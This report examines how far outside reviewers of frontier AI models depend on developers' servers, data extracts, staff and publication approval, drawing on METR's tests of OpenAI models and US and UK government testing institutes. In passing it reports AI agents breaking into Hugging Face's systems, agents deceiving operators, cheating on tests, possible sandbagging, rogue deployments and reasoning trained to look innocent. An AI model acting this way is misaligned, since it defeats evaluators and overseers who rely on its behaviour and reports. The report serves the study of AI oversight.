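# Regulator independence when AI models are examined on the developer's own infrastructure

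## What a reviewer depends on when the developer hosts the examination

Outside reviewers usually examine frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, on the developer's own equipment. A reviewer may sit in the developer's office with a company laptop, query a model that runs on the company's servers, and read logs that a company engineer extracted from a database the reviewer cannot open. Other reviewers work from their own desks, but the model still runs on the developer's machines, and they reach it through an account the developer set up and can close.

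Some reviewers are regulators, public bodies with legal powers over the developer. Others are government testing institutes without such powers, or private evaluators who work by agreement with the company. Most of the published experience comes from private evaluators, so applying its lessons to regulators is partly inference. All of them rely on developer-supplied infrastructure, meaning the servers, accounts, software tools, data extracts, computing budget and staff help that the company provides. If some part of it is incomplete or unrepresentative, a competent reviewer using sound methods can still reach a wrong conclusion.

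### The model and the ways to reach it

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run or retrain the model without the developer's knowledge. Developers therefore tend to offer reviewers an API (application programming interface) instead of a copy of the weights. The reviewer's program sends text to the company's servers and receives the model's reply, while the weights stay on those servers.

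Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A reviewer who tests a model before release may not be testing the final checkpoint. A model works as an agent when it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The record of one such run, called a transcript, contains the agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote along the way.

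*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access that an API can give a reviewer. With black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word it produced, and may let the reviewer retrain the model on chosen examples. White-box access gives a full view of the internal computations. Deeper access matters because a reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and inspecting the internals or retraining the model may reveal a dangerous ability that ordinary questions never bring out.

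### Why developers prefer to host

The risk of theft is the plainest reason for a developer to host the examination itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for several leading companies, reported two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers found a researcher's web application whose login check had silently failed, prompted the AI agent behind it to reveal an API key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. In May, a group that may have been after access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model data reachable from outside, though it believes the attackers never obtained it. These incidents put keys and test data at risk, but theft of the weights would be more serious because a developer can't recall a stolen copy the way it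 can cancel a key.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because even a limited view of a model's internals reveals something. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a reviewer can infer a model's size and architecture from word probabilities, and that evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

A reviewer who received the weights of a frontier model would also need costly machines to run it. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight models could become if malicious users retrained them, it ran the retraining experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments on that scale.

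### Where the dependence can mislead

A reviewer who tests a model through an API cannot see which model is answering and must rely on the developer to identify it. Even if the developer identifies it correctly, the reviewer can attribute an accurate observation to the wrong system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that models can change significantly during a test period of a few weeks before release, so the tested version and the released one may differ. If a safety filter around the model blocks a dangerous question, the reviewer may also record that the model could not answer it.

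Tools and computing limits determine which tests are feasible. An agent's performance depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and the chance to retry, and on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A reviewer limited to 10 million tokens would have underestimated the model and could not have detected this from the scores alone. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to draw out a model's best performance, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This probably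 improves the measurements, since the developer knows how its model tends to behave, but it also means that the developer supplies some of the tools used to test its own model.

Reviewers who work from data extracts may lack relevant data that the company left out. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two private research groups, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search for agents that had used the message board where the attack took shape. The first set was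 reasonable for finding intruders but poor for estimating what share of the agents joined in, because agents that declined or did something else were less likely to be in it. The investigators could request more data, and received it, but they had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure.

Reviewers can seldom interpret logs of this kind without help from the company's engineers. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the datasets had come about. A reviewer who relies on such help may adopt the company's explanation because no other is available, and that explanation can be wrong even if the engineers are hiding nothing. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way at the time, and its staff's understanding kept changing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that employees may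 also censor themselves around a reviewer or move delicate discussions to channels the reviewer cannot observe. It adds that long proximity to the company can weaken a reviewer's independence, a familiar concern about inspectors in older industries.

A company that sets the dates of a review can prepare for it and can, deliberately or not, cut it short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In that time a team can run the tests it already has, but it can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed. A finding of "no dangerous capability" then means little more than that the obvious attempts did not succeed, though readers of the published result may well take it as stronger evidence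 of safety.

A reviewer may also need the developer's permission to publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released with its 2025 account require outside assessors to obtain its written approval before they publish, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as its confidential information. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidentiality and check facts. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could state at the top whether the removals had affected anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, the public cannot tell whether a report is complete. A regulator with statutory powers would not need to sign such a contract, so it should depend less on the developer's permission. It may still depend as much on the developer's data extracts and engineers, because a power to demand records is of limited use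 to an official who does not know which records exist.

### Deception and innocent selection

A developer could deliberately deceive a reviewer by serving a tamer model than the one it sells, deleting unfavorable transcripts, or coaching its staff. It could also mislead a reviewer in good faith, by running a sensible keyword search that misses much of the relevant material. The resulting extract can look the same in both cases. Even a set of genuine transcripts can be misleading if relevant ones are missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI attested in writing that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but the early dataset was still too narrow to support some of the conclusions the investigators wanted to draw.

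Badly selected data and deception call for different remedies. An honest company will usually repair a bad selection once somebody points it out, so the reviewer mainly needs to know how the company chose the data and to have the right to ask for more. To guard against deception, the reviewer needs evidence that the company does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information the company provides. They can rule out material deception only at the highest. The top two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the best practice at that date corresponded to the lowest level. A clean result from a hosted examination therefore generally assumes that the host acted in good faith, and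 a careful reviewer would state this in the report.

### What independence means

A reviewer could be unable to run a test without the developer's servers even if the developer had no control over which systems the reviewer examined, which questions the reviewer asked, or what became public. Those three kinds of control matter, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) judges an assessment by them. Many accounts of independence similarly focus on who sets the terms.

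*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control over an evaluation. Design authority is control over what is tested, how it is scored and how the results are interpreted. Its stronger form is setting the rules and metrics, and its weaker form is contributing tasks or data within rules that somebody else has set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the evaluation runs on, including the terms on which they are available. An evaluator holds it only if the provider cannot withdraw those resources at will. Under this definition, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, while free credits from a cloud or AI company count only in part.

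Crossing the two gives four positions:

| | Evaluator controls infrastructure | Others control infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator controls design** | Constrained independence: limited mainly by resources | Dependent innovation: designs tests it cannot run or sustain alone |
| **Others control design** | Execution without design: runs tests that others designed | Extractive collaboration: supplies labour or data to others' work |

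A reviewer who brings original tests to a developer's servers falls under dependent innovation. Independent evaluation, as Adan and colleagues define it, has a higher bar, with three necessary conditions. First, evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider, which are the same organisation when the developer hosts. Second, they must have the operational capability to run and repeat tests. Third, they must have enough institutional continuity to keep assessing models as they change.

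The paper's evidence comes from twelve African AI evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025. Three benchmark projects had African-led design but ran on infrastructure that others controlled, and they were rated only partially independent. The two projects rated high, a Ugandan speech-recognition study and a South African project on sentiment analysis, controlled both the design and the infrastructure. No project with authority over design alone was rated above partial. The paper finds a similar division of labour in joint tests by government institutes, where the leading institutes also ran the models. This evidence is only suggestive. Adan and colleagues concede that the link is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to run tests as part of independence, and twelve cases are too few for statistical analysis. None of the twelve was a regulator's examination of a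 developer. The distinction between designing tests and running them is still useful, because a promise of editorial freedom does not remove a reviewer's dependence on someone else's infrastructure.

An assessor's financial independence is separate from its independence of mind. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors in money or API credits, and states that payment never depends on the result; some assessors decline. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. In a footnote, METR disclosed that it had been conscious of its need for good relations with companies, and of the danger that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. It said these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. A ban on payments would not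 remove this pressure, because it came from wanting future access.

An evaluator with an open mind and no money at stake may still be unable to run the tests it needs. METR's list of what an investigation of agent misbehaviour needs, as reported by the news site The Decoder, includes running every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches through the training data. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not query the main model at all because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

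### The case for hosting

The best argument for hosting is that it can let a reviewer see more than remote work allows. Deep remote access means sending credentials over the internet, and if the reviewer's network is compromised, an attacker might use them to steal weights, remove safety controls or plant a hidden backdoor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that a developer can use company-managed devices, escorts and locked review rooms on its own premises, and so can open systems that it would never expose to an outside connection.

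Some risks also cannot be assessed well remotely. How safely a company uses AI agents in its own work depends on what permissions the agents have and how staff monitor them. The developer could build a replica of that set-up, but outsiders would struggle to verify that it matched the original, and it would soon go out of date. A reviewer inside the building can question the people who run the original, follow up an odd answer the same day, and compare the records the company supplied with what happens there. That comparison makes it easier to notice when the company has left something out, which is a large part of the case for employee-like access.

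A reviewer who does not work at the developer's office will usually get API access to the same company's servers rather than a copy of the weights. That reviewer sees less and has fewer people to ask. Hosting can therefore considerably improve what a reviewer is able to do, although the developer controls the infrastructure in both cases.

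## Testing models before release through the developer's interface

In the weeks before a release, developers usually give outside testers API access to the new model and little else. METR has published the terms of several such tests, and five of its engagements in 2025 and 2026 show how the terms changed. Any lessons for regulators are again inferred from these tests.

### OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5

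OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in April 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a human author spot-checked, gives the length of METR's test as 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. The two figures would agree if OpenAI counted working days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR used only simple harnesses and expected more effort to produce higher scores. The scores were therefore a lower bound on what o3 could do.

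METR also stated that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that it could not rule out that o3 had deliberately scored below its real ability. It also reported limited access to information that it considered important for interpreting the results. Both statements appear in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, responds to draft European rules. The paper concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning.

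METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and again tested for three weeks. This time it could examine the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

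In November 2025, METR summarised OpenAI's answers to a checklist in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that no direct training pressure had taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also stated that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It noted that its GPT-5 assessment had also relied on assertions from the company.

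A reviewer can't verify the checklist answers through an API, because they concern how OpenAI trained the model and what its staff know. The answers also affect how much the model's reasoning is worth as evidence. If a company had trained a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, a reviewer would learn little about the model's intentions from reading it. The reasoning and the checklist are therefore not independent checks, because the reasoning is reassuring only if one of the checklist answers is true.

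METR also published a dated log of the November test, which lasted two weeks. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second would count as final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected its main results after this notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. It examined visible reasoning in only 81 transcripts, taken from two checkpoints. The endpoint that displayed the reasoning also lacked zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of inputs or outputs, so a reviewer using secret test questions would have risked OpenAI keeping a copy of them.

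OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of that report. METR described an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning seems right because, although METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not interfere this time, the contract would have allowed it to.

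### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined what could go wrong with the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR tested each company's most capable internal models and could read their reasoning. It also used a questionnaire and received non-public information about how the companies deploy, monitor and control their agents.

The publication terms were also better. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's posts. They had no right to approve the final report. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary that urges Congress to make such assessments mandatory, praises that arrangement but points out that companies could redact their own appendices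 and could leave without a public record that they had taken part, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access for a statement of risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". Even so, each part of the argument used material that the companies had supplied:

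| Question | Evidence from METR's own work | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks | Accounts of how staff use agents internally |
| Would they attempt harmful actions? | Cheating in METR's tests | Privately reported incidents, information about training, company experiments |
| Would anyone stop them? | Three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring by a METR researcher inside the company | Facts about model architecture, descriptions of monitoring, statements about how they trained the models' reasoning |

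The answer to the third question depends most on trust. METR judged that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. Benchmarks that the models took without written reasoning provide evidence about that need. But METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and a regulator cannot confirm such statements through API access.

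The incident count has a similar weakness. METR documented 44 cases of agents that overreached or deceived their operators, drawn from public documents, its own tests and private reports from the companies. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports candidly will contribute more cases than one that does neither, so the count is a poor measure of which company is safer. A regulator, unlike METR, could punish false or incomplete answers, but it would still need evidence from other sources to detect them.

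METR did not have the same right to publish without approval in its next model test. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, and updated answers to the questionnaire, but OpenAI again had to approve the text, as METR (2026) disclosed.

That test also produced an uncertain result that better access could not settle. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It had authority over the test's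 design, so it could publish all three, but it still relied partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues offer a scale for comparing arrangements like these. Each level sets the depth of model access, the amount of information and the length of time an examiner gets, and includes everything in the level before it.

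| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a version without harmlessness training, written reasoning, the ability to switch safety filters off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, assertions about internal results, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retraining on the reviewer's own examples, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, detailed methods behind internal results | At least 20 business days |
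| AL3 | Full view of the internal computations, retraining towards any objective, direct access to the filters | Composition of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, a reviewer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to display it. Testing the version without harmlessness training helps the reviewer tell a refusal from a real inability. If the tests find nothing, the reviewer can offer only basic assurance that no obvious vulnerability turned up. Tests can miss rare behaviour, abilities that emerge only after retraining, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how the model behaves. The reviewer also has to accept the developer's claims about its internal results.

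METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI models lasted three weeks, or 15 business days, which is less time than even AL1 requires. The GPT-5.6 Sol test seems to have met much of the AL1 standard for model access, since testers could see the model's raw reasoning and use a version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards.

AL2 lets the reviewer set a firmer upper limit on what the model can do. If a competent team retrains the model on well-chosen examples and it still fails, that is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure under ordinary prompting. The reviewer can also see whether the model or a filter stopped a request, and so judge the safeguards separately. But the reviewer can still miss latent behaviour that neither outputs nor retraining bring out, and learns no more about the training data than at AL1.

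At AL3 the reviewer can search the model's internal computations for signs of hidden abilities and compare the developer's reported results with full transcripts. Charnock and colleagues think this level probably gives the most accurate results, because researchers with this kind of access to open-weight models found harmful behaviour that input-output tests had missed. When they wrote, in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, so its value for the most capable systems is extrapolated from the open-weight work. Some false negatives would presumably remain, since a reviewer has to know what to look for inside the model.

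One kind of access does not replace another. A reviewer with the entire training dataset may still be unable to find a backdoor without seeing the model's internals, and a reviewer with only a few days cannot make much use of extra documents. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 access today. They based the levels on public information and their own reading of the EU code of practice, so private arrangements may already go further, and others may read the code differently.

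### Why "not found" differs from "absent"

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and a reviewer's query limit allows 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^50, or about 60%, even though the model has the ability. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A user who made 1,000 attempts after release would almost certainly succeed at least once.

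By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who sees n failures and no success can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 3/n. That is about 6% after 50 attempts and 1% after 300, and no number of attempts brings it to zero. Lowering this limit for agents can take a lot of computation. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, so 50 attempts could use 1.6 billion tokens and 300 attempts 9.6 billion. AL2 provides word probabilities, which would help if success meant giving one short answer, because the reviewer could read that answer's probability directly. They help much less with a long task that an agent can complete in many ways.

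A short deadline causes a different error, because the limit of 3/n applies only to the set-up the reviewer used. Suppose a better harness would raise the model's success rate from 1% to 20%, but takes two weeks to build. With that harness, 20 attempts would miss the ability only about 1% of the time. A reviewer with one week of access could not run them, and more queries with the old harness would only measure the 1% more precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluations may give a model less computing, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. A result of "not found" therefore applies only to one checkpoint with one set of tools and one budget. A few weeks of testing cannot justify "absent", which would cover every way somebody might later use or retrain the model.

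Refusals can produce the same mistake. In two biology tests by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, the models Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions. On the questions they did answer, they outscored the unreleased model under evaluation. A reviewer who counted every refusal as a wrong answer would have ranked them too low. Scoring only the answered questions could instead rank them too high, because those questions may be easier than the ones they refused.

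A reviewer without enough time can decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining was probably more useful to readers than reporting that the model had passed whatever tests were ready.

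### Security and staff time

Developers have reasons to keep tests short and limit evaluators' access. A version of the model without harmlessness training could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and details of a safety filter's weaknesses would help people bypass it. Someone who could see all of the model's internal computations might be able to reconstruct parts of it.

Charnock and colleagues reply that the weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout, and that companies can use temporary accounts, audit trails and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. Evaluators can also restrict access among their own staff. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to an unreleased model by an animal codename. These measures reduce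 the risk but don't remove it, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. On this risk, the case for AL2 is stronger than for AL3 because AL2 exposes much less of the model.

Staff time may be the harder constraint. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying its work with METR required "significant science and engineering support". A commenter on the post who seemed to know the project said this was because engineers had to keep the test model running, with proper access controls, while they were rebuilding the systems it ran on, and because both organisations kept changing their points of contact. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard protocols and a dedicated liaison, which would save some negotiation but would not keep a model online.

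They also argue that, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. This inference is weak, because volunteering for a week of queries doesn't show that a company would accept a month of retraining experiments. Longer access could delay a release, and it leaves more time for the model to change during testing. A regulator could require a company to accept the delay and repeat the tests on the final version, but it would still need the company's engineers to keep the model running.

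## Government testing institutes in the United States, Britain and their joint exercises

The institutes that test frontier models for the US and British governments work by agreement with developers, as METR does, and a developer can turn them down. But they have a public standing that METR lacks, and might be able to bargain harder over the terms of a test.

### What the institutes can ask for

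The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed agreements. The agreements are voluntary, so the centre can ask for any kind of access but cannot compel a company to grant it.

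In practice, the companies have given the centre a good deal of access. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

NIST's announcement leaves out most of what readers need to judge the centre's independence from the companies. It does not specify whether the models normally run on company or government machines, who provides the harness and the computing budget, how many days access lasts, or whether a company must approve what the centre publishes. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members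 of Congress. METR, by contrast, disclosed when it received each GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint and how many transcripts it read. The centre has done 40 evaluations, but without similar details readers cannot tell whether any of them was thorough.

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute without statutory powers, so the institute too has needed developers' consent to test unreleased models. Its budget is about eight times that of the US centre, which receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute's token budgets in the cyber tests that OpenAI cited were large enough for long agent tasks, but their size doesn't show who paid for them or whose servers the model ran on. The joint tests with other governments described below show more of how the institute works, but not where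 unreleased models run when it tests them alone, who supplies the tools, how long its access lasts, or who approves its reports.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to prepare a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the most capable models. NIST has only a consultative role in both, and the order does not mention its testing centre.

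The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer provides access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it some time before the public does. The developer and the government select these partners together. Any 30 consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full period just reaches the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as the minimum for their lowest level of access. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer fewer.

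Section 3 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the time allowed is too short. The Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows the government can do this may feel less free to refuse a review, even though the order makes it voluntary.

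Officials finished the framework on schedule and presented it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most public information about its contents comes from reporters' unnamed sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the models. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, which would reduce the risk of testing one checkpoint and releasing another.

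Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, so the centre's existing agreements may be a fair guide to it. Both leave the main questions about infrastructure open:

| Question | The centre's agreements | The voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the models run? | Not stated, though classified environments are possible | In high-security storage; reports do not identify whose |
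| Who supplies the tools? | Not stated | The government develops the cyber benchmark; nothing public on other tools |
| How long does access last? | Not stated; covers tests before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who approves publication? | Not stated | Nondisclosure terms apply, but their text is secret |

A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that the companies in the meeting had commented on a draft but could not scan or photograph the final document. Even they had to work partly from memory. People familiar with the process still did not know who would review the models. A White House official said only that work with industry on the framework was continuing. Companies outside the meeting knew less, as did foreign governments that might have hoped to become trusted partners. The White House declined to comment when Axios' *White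 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the decision not to publish.

Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to enforce the request. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, listed 30 records totalling 60 pages in a letter of 30 October and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated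 31 July. The office cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged government communications.

Some of this secrecy has a plausible purpose, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and detailed results could help an attacker. These reasons apply much less to the terms of access. Publishing whose servers a model runs on, or whether the developer can block a report, would reveal little about the test itself and would let outsiders judge how far the government relies on the developer.

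### Independence from politicians

The centre also stopped publishing its results. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. In August, members of Congress began asking about the lack of published reports. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, describes the centre as still not publishing its research.

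In the same report, two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It issued a statement that did not address the claim but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

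In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, had reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office withheld the framework. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. This report and the previous account are compatible, but both rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows that anyone altered a finding.

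These events concern an institute's independence from its own government, whereas METR's tests raise the question of independence from the developer. An institute could have unlimited time to test a model on its own machines with its own tools and still be unable to publish because a minister objected. METR has no minister above it, but it needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Better model access would help METR's testers but would not help an institute whose superiors suppress its reports. That institute would need legal protection for its publications and its leadership. The US centre seems to have had little protection for either. Its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute then served as acting director.

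An elected government can reasonably decide which risks its institute should study first, and NIST said openly in May that the centre's older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives. Control over results is harder to defend, because readers cannot tell whether officials have softened a reassuring finding. Critics cited by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, developers could influence the results through political control, without touching the servers or the tests.

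Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. More money would buy computing and engineers, which would reduce the centre's reliance on developers, but it might make the centre more dependent on the officials who provided the money.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing private evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former laboratory employees are well suited to the work. A public institute could offer testers without those ties, but its findings would reassure people only if they trusted the government to publish unfavourable results. Curi also reports that the White House prefers that the industry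 find ways to police itself.

### Who designed and who ran the joint tests

An institute can also depend on another government. Between November 2024 and July 2025, an international network of AI safety institutes held three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code what each of the ten member institutes did in each exercise. The first exercise was a pilot that compared one model's performance across languages and benchmarks. The second covered ten languages and some cybersecurity tests, and the third tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber abilities. The United States did not take part in the third, so there are 29 records instead of 30.

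The coding separates designing an exercise, or contributing new parts to it, from running the models. The table counts exercises, out of those in which the institute had a recorded role:

| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | none |
| Canada | none of 2 | none | none |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | none | none |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | none |
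| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Kenya | none of 2 | 1 of 2 | none |
| Singapore | all 3 | all 3 | all 3 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | none |
| United Kingdom | all 3 | all 3 | all 3 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Institutes ran models in all eight of their leading roles in the joint exercises, but in only five of the fourteen other recorded roles. The UK institute led the cybersecurity strand of the second and third exercises, ran the tests in both, and supplied a statistical framework for the third.

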